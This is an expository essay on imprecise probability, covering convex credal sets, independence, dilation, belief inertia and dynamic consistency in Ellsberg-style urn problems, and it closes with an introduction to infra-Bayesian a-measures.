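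Disagreements between people show why convexity matters. In an example from Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), George and Tony have to deliberate together although their probabilities differ. Levi thinks they should retreat, at least for the sake of argument, from their own opinions to a shared point of view. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, follow him in treating a set of distributions as a model of rational consensus. It would be strange for a shared starting point to allow George's opinion and Tony's but rule out every compromise. Someone torn between two opinions of her own is in much the same position.

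The argument is persuasive if the members of the set are opinions, but not if they are hypotheses about the coin. No coin in the example has a bias of 1/2, so a list of hypotheses should leave that value out. But someone who thinks the two biases are equally likely has a probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss. An agent who keeps only the two original distributions allows certainty that the bias is 1/4 and certainty that it is 3/4, but rules out being unsure which is right.

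### What mixing does to independence

Now toss the coin twice. Whichever bias it has, the tosses are independent, so the probability of two heads is 1/16 or 9/16. The equal mixture gives two heads a probability of 5/16. It also gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, so independence would require 1/4. If the mixture gives weight w to the bias of 3/4, then

$$P(\text{two heads})-P(\text{heads})^2=\frac{w(1-w)}{4},$$

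which is 0 only when w is 0 or 1. The hull therefore contains just two distributions that make the tosses independent. Under all the others, heads on one toss makes heads on the other more likely. With equal weights, the probability rises from 1/2 to 5/8.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, regard the loss of independence under averaging as the most serious defect of convex sets. People often judge things to be independent on the basis of reliable causal knowledge, and large problems are hard to compute without such judgements. Averaging can also destroy conditional independence. They give an example with three variables in a chain, where the outer two are independent given the middle one under each of two distributions but not under their average.

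Kyburg and Pittarelli also object that convex sets cannot express "either this or that". For example, a die has been made so that the probabilities of 1 and 2 are either 1/12 and 3/12 or the other way round, while the other faces have 1/6 each. A belief function can put mass 1/12 on {1}, 1/12 on {2} and 1/6 on {1, 2}, but it cannot express the constraint that the mass on {1, 2} must go entirely to one face. They add that betting at any odds between the extremes is bound to lose in the long run. This is too strong, because if the agent posts a probability of 1/6 for a 1, an opponent gains only by taking the right side of the bet, and he doesn't know which side that is either. Posting the wrong extreme could cost her twice as much per bet as posting 1/6.

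We can keep both convexity and the judgement of independence by including the bias in the outcome space, so that an outcome is a bias together with the results of two tosses. The belief set then contains all the distributions under which the tosses are independent given the bias and heads has the probability given by the bias. These distributions differ only in the weight w, and mixing two of them produces another with an intermediate weight, so the set is convex. Ignoring the bias gives back the hull, with its dependent tosses. The tosses are dependent there because one toss provides information about the bias, which does not imply a physical link between them. This answers the complaint about causal knowledge but requires a larger outcome space. It leaves open whether the agent should regard every w as permissible.

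### A Dutch book in expectation?

A Dutch book is a collection of bets that an agent considers fair but that together give her a sure loss. Kyburg and Pittarelli claim that an agent who bets according to a mixture can similarly be "booked in expectation", meaning that her long-run expectation is negative in every state of the world consistent with her beliefs.

Their agent thinks that a coin's bias p is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. She sets her odds by the equal mixture of the two extreme cases, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads-then-tails a probability of 0.17. Her opponent sells her, for $13, a ticket that pays $100 on two heads. He also buys from her, for $25.50, a ticket that pays $150 on heads-then-tails. Both prices are fair by her odds. His expected gain in dollars is

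$$(13-100p^2)+\big(150p(1-p)-25.5\big)=10-250(p-0.3)^2.$$

This is positive for every p strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, reaches $10 at 0.3, and is 0 at both ends.

The agent does not face a sure loss, because she loses $137.50 on heads-then-tails but gains $112.50 on two heads and $12.50 on each of the other outcomes. She isn't booked in expectation by Kyburg and Pittarelli's own definition either, because her expectation is 0 rather than negative when p is 0.1 or 0.5. They do say that it is negative "almost everywhere". The exceptions are unavoidable because the bets have an expected value of 0 under the mixture, so their expected values under the distributions being mixed must average 0 and cannot all be negative. If 0.1 and 0.5 were the only possible biases, the agent would lose nothing in expectation.

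What remains is a weaker charge, that she can never expect to gain and may expect to lose. But an agent who respects independence is open to it too. Suppose that she settles on a bias of 0.3 and treats the tosses as independent, so that two heads has a probability of 0.09 and heads-then-tails has 0.21. The opponent now reverses his trades. He buys the $100 ticket from her for $9 and sells her the $150 ticket for $31.50, and his expected gain is

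$$(100p^2-9)+\big(31.5-150p(1-p)\big)=250(p-0.3)^2,$$

which is positive everywhere except at 0.3.

Neither version of the charge applies to an agent who spreads her weight evenly over all biases from 0.1 to 0.5. If a bet is fair by her odds, its expected value averages 0 over that range, so an expected loss at some biases means an expected gain at others. Yet she treats the tosses as dependent, giving two heads a probability of about 0.103, whereas independence would give 0.09. The weak charge therefore applies to people who give no weight to biases they consider possible, whether or not they mix.

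An agent with a credal set also doesn't have to bet at the odds given by any one distribution in it. If she uses Walley's separate buying and selling prices, she will pay at most $1 for the ticket on two heads and sell the other for no less than $37.50, so she makes neither trade.

It takes a choice among at least three options to distinguish a set of distributions from its convex hull. An offer that the agent can only accept or refuse can't do it, because if accepting is at least as good as refusing under a mixture of distributions in the set, it is at least as good under one of those distributions.

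### Choices that reveal the gap

For the coin with a bias of 1/4 or 3/4, suppose the agent can choose a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure payment of 0.55. Under either bias, one of the bets is worth 3/4, so the sure payment is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. The convex hull also contains the distribution with p = 1/2, under which each bet is worth 1/2 and the sure payment is best, so E-admissibility permits it when the belief set is the hull.

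Kyburg and Pittarelli give a similar example and consider the extra option a case of needless indecision. Raising the sure payment to 0.74 makes that view hard to accept. With only the two biases in the set, E-admissibility still requires the agent to bet, although she has no idea which bet is better. Compared with taking the sure payment, she gains 0.01 in expected value if she picks the right bet and loses 0.49 if she doesn't. Anyone who thought the biases about equally likely would take the 0.74, and it is hard to see why having no opinion about them should forbid it.

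A *choice function* takes a list of options and returns the admissible ones. In *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) use E-admissibility without requiring the set of distributions to be convex. They show that any two different sets of distributions, whatever their shape, lead to different choices from some list of options.

The proof constructs a test for each distribution p. Suppose first that p gives every outcome a positive probability. Offer the agent a sure payment of 1 and, for each outcome x, a ticket that pays 1/p(x) if x happens. Under p, every ticket is worth exactly 1, so all the options are equally good. Any other distribution q gives some outcome a higher probability than p does, and under q the ticket on that outcome is worth more than 1. The sure payment is therefore admissible exactly when p is in the set. (The published version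 scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and deals separately with outcomes of probability 0.)

The test even distinguishes the 61 possible urns from the line segment that contains them. Let p be the distribution for an urn with 30.5 black balls and 29.5 yellow ones. If the agent keeps only the 61 compositions, the ticket on black is worth more than 1 when there are at least 31 black balls, and the ticket on yellow is worth more than 1 when there are at most 30, so the sure payment is never best. If the agent keeps the whole segment, the sure payment is admissible because the segment includes p.

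Seidenfeld and colleagues also give axioms for such choice functions. For example, an inadmissible option must stay inadmissible when other options are added, and an option that is inadmissible when random mixtures are available must stay inadmissible when they are removed. Maximality violates the second of these axioms. In the earlier example, it permitted a sure 0.45 even though a coin toss between the two bets would beat it. Maximin violates their independence axiom. Every set of distributions, convex or not, yields a choice function that satisfies the axioms. The converse also holds, except that the representation may need utilities that vary slightly from state to state.

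### Paying for the weather report

Their main argument against convexity concerns two medical experts. Expert 1 gives a probability of 0.4 that a patient has a certain allergy and 0.2 that the day is sunny. Expert 2 gives 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent. Treatment T₁ is worth 1 if the patient does not have the allergy and 0 otherwise, and T₂ is worth 1 if he has it and 0 otherwise. A third option, T₃, is to pay 0.01 for a weather report, then use T₁ if it is cloudy and T₂ if it is sunny.

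| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T₂ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T₃ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose T₃, so it is not E-admissible if the belief set contains only their two distributions. It becomes E-admissible if the set is the convex hull of those distributions. Seidenfeld and his co-authors find this unacceptable because both experts agree that the weather is medically irrelevant.

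The numbers are close to those of the coin. T₃ is worth 0.55 under both experts, and so under every mixture, so it plays the role of the sure payment. A defender of convexity can also explain why knowing the weather is useful to someone who is unsure which expert to trust. Expert 2 expects sun and expert 1 does not, so a sunny day is evidence for expert 2, who thinks the allergy likelier. Under the equal mixture, sun raises the probability of the allergy from 0.5 to 0.56, so someone who holds that opinion has good reason to check the weather. But the hull does not preserve everything the experts agree on. If the set is meant to do that, I think Seidenfeld and his co-authors have the better argument.

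The example also depends on the agent committing to the whole plan in advance. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that if she would choose a treatment only after buying the report, the rules they favour for sequences of choices forbid buying it, whether or not the set is convex. After either report, the probability of an allergy still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and both treatments remain admissible, so she cannot count on choosing as T₃ prescribes.

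### What independence can mean for a set

Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, recalls that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce raised the problem of independence with him in the 1970s. Levi's answer was that, when an agent's probabilities are indeterminate, the only distinction to draw is whether learning one thing changes her credal state about another. In the two-toss hull, the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 before the first toss. After heads on the first, the probability changes for each mixture, but the new values are still averages of 1/4 and 3/4 and cover the same range. The first toss is therefore irrelevant to the second for the set as a whole, though not for most of its members.

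For a single distribution, two variables are independent if learning about one does not affect the other, or equivalently if their joint distribution is a product. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (De Campos and Moral, 1995) explains that these definitions are not equivalent for convex sets, and that the product condition can apply either to the individual distributions or to the set as a whole. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (Cozman, 1998) counts five types of independence in that paper's review. The table gives four conditions that cover the main ideas, using the example of two separate coins that each have a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The last column gives the lowest probability that the coins land the same way up, using the largest set that meets the condition.

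| Concept | Condition | Lowest probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of every member | Every distribution in the set is a product | 3/8 |
| Strong independence | Every extreme point is a product | 3/8 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | Learning the first coin's result leaves all lower expectations about the second unchanged | 1/4 |
| Epistemic independence | Irrelevance in both directions | 1/4 |

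Only the requirement that every member of the set be a product distribution conflicts with convexity. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman calls this requirement excessive from a behavioural point of view because it distinguishes a set from its convex hull. Strong independence gives the same lower expectations and allows mixtures of product distributions. Cozman considers strong independence reasonable when the set represents an unknown true distribution, or when several experts agree that every lower expectation should come from a distribution with independence.

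The epistemic conditions, which go back to Walley, are weaker. They allow a distribution that gives two heads and two tails a probability of 1/8 each and the two mixed results 3/8 each. Once one coin has landed, the other has a probability of heads of 1/4 or 3/4, which is within the range, although the coins differ three times out of four. Irrelevance also need not be symmetric. The first coin is irrelevant to the second in the set of all distributions that keep the first coin's probability of heads within the range, and the second's too after either result of the first. One distribution in this set gives the first coin a probability of heads of 1/4, and the second 1/4 after heads and 3/4 after tails. Under that distribution, heads on the second coin lowers the probability of heads on the first to 1/10, well outside its range.

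So independence defined through lower expectations is compatible with convexity, which is a sufficient reply for Levi's side if the agent uses maximin. It does not resolve the medical example, where the weather is epistemically irrelevant to the allergy for the convex hull, but E-admissibility still permits the agent to commit to paying for it. Levi postponed answering the objections of Seidenfeld and his colleagues and continued to endorse convexity. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* examines the stronger kind of irrelevance that their example suggests. The paper finds that it has very strong consequences and suggests that these might be used to argue for E-admissibility as the decision rule.

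## Conditioning a credal set on evidence

To judge whether one coin is irrelevant to another, we need to know what happens to a credal set when the agent learns something. The usual answer is *elementwise conditioning*, which applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. If C is the credal set and E is the event that the agent learns, the new set is

$$C_E=\{p(\cdot\mid E):p\in C,\ p(E)>0\},\qquad p(A\mid E)=\frac{p(A\cap E)}{p(E)}.$$

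Cozman and colleagues report that "conditioning" a credal set generally means applying this rule. The rule can leave an agent less certain no matter what she observes, and it can make her abandon a plan she previously thought best.

### Bayes' rule for every member

Suppose first that every member of C gives E a positive probability. Updating the mixture wp + (1 − w)q on E gives a mixture of p(·|E) and q(·|E), with weights proportional to w·p(E) and (1 − w)·q(E). The weights shift towards whichever distribution gave E the higher probability, but the result is still a mixture, so the updated set is convex. We can also find this set by updating only the extreme points of C and taking their convex hull. For the urn bettor who hears "not yellow", this gives the same range for the probability of red as before, from 1/3 to 1.

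Walley's generalised Bayes rule, which works with the prices of called-off gambles, gives the same lower expectations. Let 1_E be the gamble that pays 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. The rule requires the new lower expectation μ of f to solve

$$\min_{p\in C}p\big(1_E(f-\mu)\big)=0,\qquad\text{where}\quad p\big(1_E(f-\mu)\big)=p(E)\,\big(p(f\mid E)-\mu\big).$$

Since p(E) is positive, the expression is non-negative for every p exactly when μ is at most the smallest value of p(f|E). The solution is therefore this smallest value, which is the lower expectation of f for C_E.

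Unlike an ordinary lower expectation, a lower conditional expectation requires minimizing a ratio, p(f|E) = p(1_E f)/p(E). Cozman and his co-authors recommend the Charnes–Cooper transformation, which turns the problem back into a linear program. We can easily see why this works by using cones of measures. Instead of scaling each measure m in the cone to total mass 1, we scale it so that its mass on E is 1. The conditional expectation is then m(1_E f), which is linear in m.

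The equation for μ has more than one solution if E has a lower probability of 0. A member with p(E) = 0 contributes 0 to the minimum whatever μ is, so the minimum is 0 for every μ up to the smallest p(f|E) among the other members. Taking the highest solution amounts to dropping the members that ruled E out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the standard assumption. The cautious alternative is to take the lowest payoff of f on E, which means complete ignorance about everything within E. (These are the two answers that Bea and Ann gave earlier.)

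For example, suppose the yellow balls come in two shades, and the bettor knows that at least half of them are pale. She draws a yellow ball but can't make out its shade. Before the draw, yellow had a lower probability of 0 because the urn might have contained no yellow balls. If she drops the all-black distribution, the probability that the ball is pale is still at least 1/2. Under the cautious rule, she would lose this bound because of a possibility that the draw has ruled out, so dropping seems better here. A technical drawback of dropping is that the remaining distributions may not form a closed set. If C contains every distribution on a, b and c with p(a) ≥ p(b)², then after she learns that c did not occur, the probability of a can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never 0. And if every member gives E probability 0, as in Moral's example, dropping leaves no distributions.

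### Dilation

Let X be the toss of a fair coin, and let Y be an event, independent of the toss, whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. The joint probabilities are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Y occurs | p/2 | p/2 |
| Y does not occur | (1 − p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

Someone now tells the agent that X and Y "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and Y occurred, or it landed tails and Y did not. A match has probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for every p, so

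$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{p/2}{1/2}=p.$$

The probability of heads was exactly 1/2, and now it can be anywhere in [0, 1]. If the agent had learned instead that X and Y do not match, the probability of heads would have been 1 − p, which also covers [0, 1]. This is an example of *dilation*, in which the agent's interval for some event becomes wider whatever she observes. Requiring convexity doesn't cause the dilation, since the joint distributions depend linearly on p and already form a line segment.

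In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman characterised the sets that are prone to dilation. They showed that if learning whether B occurred strictly dilates A, the agent's convex set must contain a distribution that makes A and B independent. Suppose that learning B lowers the bottom of the interval for A and raises the top. Some member p then has p(A|B) below the old lower probability of A, and so below p(A), so B is evidence against A under p. Likewise, B is evidence for A under some other member q. The dependence between A and B changes continuously from negative to positive along the line segment from p to q, so it is 0 somewhere on the segment.

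When all the members agree on the probability of A, as they do for the coin, dilation occurs exactly when B raises the probability of A under some members and lowers it under others. A match raises the probability of heads if p is above 1/2 and lowers it if p is below 1/2. Dilation does not occur if A and B are independent under every member. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, where statisticians use sets of priors to test how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

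The philosopher Roger White (2010) based an objection on the coin. He takes a proposition about which you know nothing and writes whichever is true, the proposition or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. You see the proposition land face up. It seems absurd that this should affect your opinion about heads, since you have no idea whether the proposition is true. White also argues from Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, by which your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later. You know your interval for heads will be [0, 1] whichever side you see, so it should be [0, 1] now, even though you know the coin is fair.

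James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities, denies that the evidence is irrelevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, seeing the proposition is irrelevant to heads only under a member of the set with p = 1/2. Under every other member it is evidence, but members differ on whether it raises or lowers the probability of heads. The interval also leaves out part of the agent's belief. After a match, the agent believes that heads is true if and only if Y is true, and after a mismatch, that heads is true if and only if Y is false. These are different states of belief with the same interval for heads. Each member also satisfies Reflection. Under a member with p = 0.9, the probability of heads will move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the average is 0.5, its current value.

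Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account, combined with Reflection, can still lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of the account therefore have to show what is wrong with Reflection or accept an exact probability for heads in White's puzzle. Much depends on how Reflection applies to a set. The set satisfies Reflection if the principle applies to each member. If it applies to intervals instead, the agent has to give up her knowledge that the coin is fair because of something she is about to learn, which looks worse than dilation.

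Joyce's side also has a good argument from betting. After a match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on Y pays, so an agent who has no definite price for the bet on Y can hardly be required to have one for the bet on heads.

The effect on choices remains awkward. Suppose a maximin agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure payment of 0.4. She takes the bet, which has an expected value of 1/2. But if she first learns whether X and Y match, the lower expectation of the bet falls to 0 either way, and she takes the 0.4. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to 0.1 to avoid being told. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a result of Ramsey and Good, that free information is always worth having before a final decision. The information would do no harm if she could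 commit to the bet beforehand, so the loss comes from her later choice.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a model with confidences about confidences. It argues, partly from a conjecture, that the first-order confidences implied by the highest order effectively do not dilate, although lower-order confidences still can.

### Belief inertia

A second well-known problem listed in the same paper is that evidence hardly narrows some sets. Suppose that the urn bettor may draw a ball, look at it and put it back as often as she likes, and that her set contains every distribution over the 61 possible compositions. The first black ball rules out the composition with no black balls, and the first yellow ball rules out the one with 60 black balls. No later draw rules out any others. Even if a third of the next thousand balls are black, the probability of black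 on the following draw still ranges from 1/90 to 59/90.

This is *belief inertia*. With two hypotheses, it happens because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a fixed number, the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the evidence. If the prior odds take every value from 0 to infinity, so do the posterior odds.

Restricting the set to well-behaved priors does not help by itself. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin's unknown chance of heads θ with a *Beta prior*, whose density is proportional to

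$$\theta^{\,st-1}(1-\theta)^{\,s(1-t)-1},\qquad s>0,\quad 0<t<1.$$

Here t is the probability of heads on the first toss, and s measures how firmly the agent holds that opinion, in units of imaginary tosses. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{st+h}{s+n}.$$

For any single Beta prior, this approaches the observed frequency h/n as n grows. Now take the set of all Beta priors and suppose that 7 of 10 tosses land heads. The prior with s = 1,000,000 and t = 0.01 still gives heads a probability of about 0.01, and the one with the same s and t = 0.99 still gives it about 0.99. By making s large enough, we can find a prior in the set that gives heads any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The same is true after a million tosses, because the set always includes priors with s so large that the data barely change their predictions.

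Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which he published in 1996, repairs this by fixing s and letting only t vary. (The Dirichlet distribution generalises the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.) If we include the limits at t = 0 and t = 1, the probability of heads on the next toss lies in the interval

$$\left[\frac{h}{s+n},\ \frac{h+s}{s+n}\right].$$

With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, this interval is [7/12, 9/12]. Before any toss it is [0, 1], which is appropriate for an agent who knows nothing about the coin. The width after n tosses is s/(s + n), which is 1/6 after ten tosses and about 0.02 after a hundred.

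The model also avoids the problem that shades of yellow posed for the principle of indifference. Suppose we draw 10 balls from a bag of unknown contents and 3 are black. For s = 2, the probability that the next ball is black lies between 3/12 and 5/12, however finely we divide the other colours. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the proportions gets 4/13 if she counts three colours and 4/14 if she counts four.

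The cost is that somebody has to choose s, and no value of s represents complete ignorance about the coin. Consider the probability that the first two tosses differ. Under a Beta prior it is 2st(1 − t)/(s + 1), which is largest at t = 1/2, where it equals

$$\frac{s}{2(s+1)}.$$

For s = 2, the upper probability that the first two tosses differ is 1/3. An agent who has never seen the coin must then assign a probability of at least 2/3 to the two tosses landing the same way, although for a fair coin it would be 1/2. This happens because the model excludes every prior concentrated near a fair coin. Raising s to 10 raises the upper probability that the tosses differ to 5/11, but 7 heads in 10 tosses then give the much wider interval [7/20, 17/20]. As s grows without limit, the model again allows priors concentrated near a fair coin, but the inertia also returns.

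Walley accepted this kind of trade-off. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, but he thought priors close to it could still lead to reasonable ones. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

Another idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as needing more work, is an update rule that discards priors that made the evidence extremely improbable. The stubborn prior with t = 0.01 gave 7 heads in 10 tosses a probability of roughly one in a trillion, whereas a prior concentrated around 0.7 gave it about 0.27. Discarding the stubborn prior seems sensible, but the rule needs a threshold, which is as hard to justify as a value of s.

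### A reversal of choice in the urn

In Ellsberg's urn problem, the bettor prefers a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow because their worst-case chances of winning are 2/3 and 1/3. Before the bet pays out, someone looks at the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, elementwise conditioning gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case chances are now 0 for black-or-yellow and 1/3 for red-or-yellow, so she now prefers red-or-yellow.

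Any of the 60 balls that are not black are yellow, so a bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 in every urn. Once yellow is ruled out, the probability of winning depends on the unknown number of black balls.

If she doesn't look ahead, she can make trades that leave her worse off whatever color the ball is. Suppose she starts with a ticket on red-or-yellow. She pays 0.10 to exchange it for a ticket on black-or-yellow, and if she hears "not yellow" she pays another 0.10 to change back. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1, so she has wasted 0.10. If it isn't, she holds the ticket she started with and has wasted 0.20.

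The reversal doesn't depend on extreme distributions such as the all-yellow urn. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn with the same proportions but a narrower credal set. In the colours used here, the probability of black ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. After the bettor learns "not yellow", the lower probability is 4/9 for red and 3/7 for black, so the bettor still switches.

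A different updating rule cannot fix this either, as long as the updated preferences depend only on what can still happen. Once the bettor knows that the ball is not yellow, the choice between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow differs from the choice between red and black only in what the bets would have paid on yellow. If she ignores those payoffs, she must choose the same colour in both problems. In Ellsberg's pattern she prefers red to black but black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, so one of these choices has to change. *Maximum-likelihood updating*, for instance, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. Here the only one left is the all-black urn, under which black has a probability of 2/3. She therefore keeps her choice of black-or-yellow but switches from red to black in the other problem.

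In economics, *consequentialism* means ignoring payoffs in events that have been ruled out, and *dynamic consistency* means keeping to the plan that was best in advance when the foreseen event occurs. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences cannot satisfy both in this problem. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, ran a version of the urn experiment in which subjects chose both before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, while most ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one.

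The decision rule matters as well. Suppose that an agent prefers f to g only if f has a higher expected value under every distribution in her set, and otherwise has no preference. If f and g pay the same outside E, then for each p

$$p(f)-p(g)=p(E)\,\big(p(f\mid E)-p(g\mid E)\big).$$

The two sides have the same sign whenever p(E) is positive, so learning E cannot reverse a preference. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, reports that elementwise conditioning guarantees dynamic consistency for traders with incomplete preferences of this kind. Maximin lacks this guarantee because it may evaluate each option with a different member of the set, and the observation can change which members it uses. The agent with incomplete preferences is consistent, but she has no preference between the two bets at either stage.

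### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both principles and change the credal set. Suppose that the agent will learn which of two events, E or its complement E′, has occurred. A set C is *rectangular* for this information if, for any three members m, p and q, it also contains

$$m(E)\,p(\cdot\mid E)+m(E')\,q(\cdot\mid E').$$

A credal set is rectangular if the agent can take the probability of E from one member, her opinions after E from another, and her opinions after E′ from a third, and the combination is still in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who uses maximin at every stage, and considers only what can still happen, is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she conditions each of its members.

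Rectangularity works because it lets her find worst cases in stages. She can find the lower expectation of a gamble after each observation, treat these values as payoffs, and take their lower expectation. In a rectangular set, some member always combines the worst probabilities for the observations with the worst conditional probabilities after each one, so the result equals the lower expectation of the original gamble. An option that is better after every observation is then at least as good beforehand. For other sets, the staged value can be too low. Black-or-yellow has a value of 0 after "not yellow" and 1 after "yellow", so its staged value is the lower probability of yellow, which is 0, although its lower expectation is 2/3.

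Any credal set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn, the probability y of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1. The rectangular set combines these freely. Its vertices, in the order red, black, yellow, are

$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0\right),\quad(1,0,0),\quad\left(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23\right),\quad\left(\tfrac19,\tfrac29,\tfrac23\right).$$

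The original line segment is one diagonal of this four-sided figure. Epstein and Schneider draw such sets in the triangle of distributions, bounded by two lines parallel to a side and two rays from the opposite corner. The last vertex combines the 60 yellow balls of one possible urn with the one-to-two ratio of red to black in another, as if the urn held 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow. The bettor knows that the urn holds 30 red balls, but in her new set the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

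| Bet | Original set | After "not yellow" | Rectangular set, before the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

With the rectangular set, the bettor prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow from the start. She avoids a reversal only by giving up the preference for black-or-yellow that Ellsberg's pattern requires.

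The enlargement also depends on what she expects to learn. If she were going to learn whether the ball is *red*, the original set would already be rectangular, since red has probability 1/3 in every member and black can have any share of the rest. It seems odd that her beliefs about the same urn should depend on what she is about to learn. The fair coin has the same problem. For an agent who will learn whether X and Y match, the smallest rectangular set gives heads every probability from 0 to 1 before she learns anything, which is what Reflection required in White's argument.

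Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting. They reply that without it we cannot explain behaviour unless we add assumptions about how an agent settles conflicts between her earlier and later selves. Rectangular sets are also natural when the agent's evidence concerns one step at a time. She can choose any credal set for the next observation at each point, and exactly one rectangular set has those one-step beliefs. De Cooman reaches the same kind of model by attaching a set of desirable gambles to each point of an event tree, and he shows that the lower expectations can be computed backwards from the end. For a Markov chain, where beliefs about the next state depend only on the present one, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Rectangular sets fit the urn badly because they leave out the dependence between its two stages. Since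 the number of red balls is known, more yellow balls mean fewer black ones, and so a higher probability of red if the ball is not yellow.

### Accepting the reversal or keeping to a plan

A bettor who keeps the original set can plan for her change of mind. She knows that a bet on black-or-yellow will in effect become a bet on red-or-yellow if she hears "not yellow" and is free to switch. She would pay up to 1/3 not to hear the signal, or to be held to her first choice. This avoids the wasted fees, but she has to guard against her own later choices.

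Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) offer a different updating rule, under which agents evaluate gambles by backward induction and consider only payoffs that are still possible. These agents keep the same preferences but may care when the uncertainty resolves, even if the information would not affect any decision.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their rules apply Bayes' rule only to some of the distributions, chosen so that the original plan remains the best one. The choice depends on the plan and on the options that were available. Suppose the urn bettor has a third option in both problems, which pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black and, if it is yellow, the same as the other options (0 in the first problem and 1 in the second). In advance she still prefers red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second. After she learns "not yellow", red remains best only if every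 updated distribution gives red a probability of at least 0.6, and black-or-yellow remains best only if every one gives red at most 0.4. Hanany and Klibanoff use an option of this kind to show that no single updated set can serve in both problems.

As an account of belief this is hard to accept, since the bettor has the same evidence about the same ball in both cases. It makes more sense as a way of carrying out a plan, but she could also do that without updating, by continuing to rank whole plans with her original set. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she would still count the payoff of 1 that both bets would have given her on yellow, so black-or-yellow would still beat red-or-yellow by 2/3 to 1/3. She would have to remember what her bets pay on yellow, an outcome she knows did not occur.

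## From credal sets to infradistributions

A bettor who keeps ranking whole plans after she hears "not yellow" has to remember what her bets would have paid on yellow. In infra-Bayesianism, that information is part of the belief itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory in 2020 in a series of posts, beginning with Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. (Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym, as adamShimi notes in a guide to the series.) nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose hypotheses need not include the true one. The theory's basic objects generalise credal sets and can be understood without any reference to learning.

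### A mass and a constant

A distribution p in a credal set values a gamble f at p(f). Kosoy and Appel let the total mass differ from 1 and attach a constant. An *a-measure* (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number of at least 0. It values f at

$$m(f)+b.$$

If m is not zero, we can write it as λp, where λ is its total mass and p is a distribution. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call λ the scale and b the offset.

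The mass and the constant preserve information that elementwise conditioning discards. The mass can record the probability that a distribution assigned to the agent's observation, and the constant can hold the payoff she would have received on the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

For a set B of such pairs, the value of f is its worst case,

$$h(f)=\inf_{(m,b)\in B}\big(m(f)+b\big),$$

where inf is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum if there is one. From here on, gambles pay between 0 and 1 at every outcome. An agent with bounded utility can always choose her units to make this true, but the two ends of the range now matter, because 0 is the worst payoff possible and 1 is the best.

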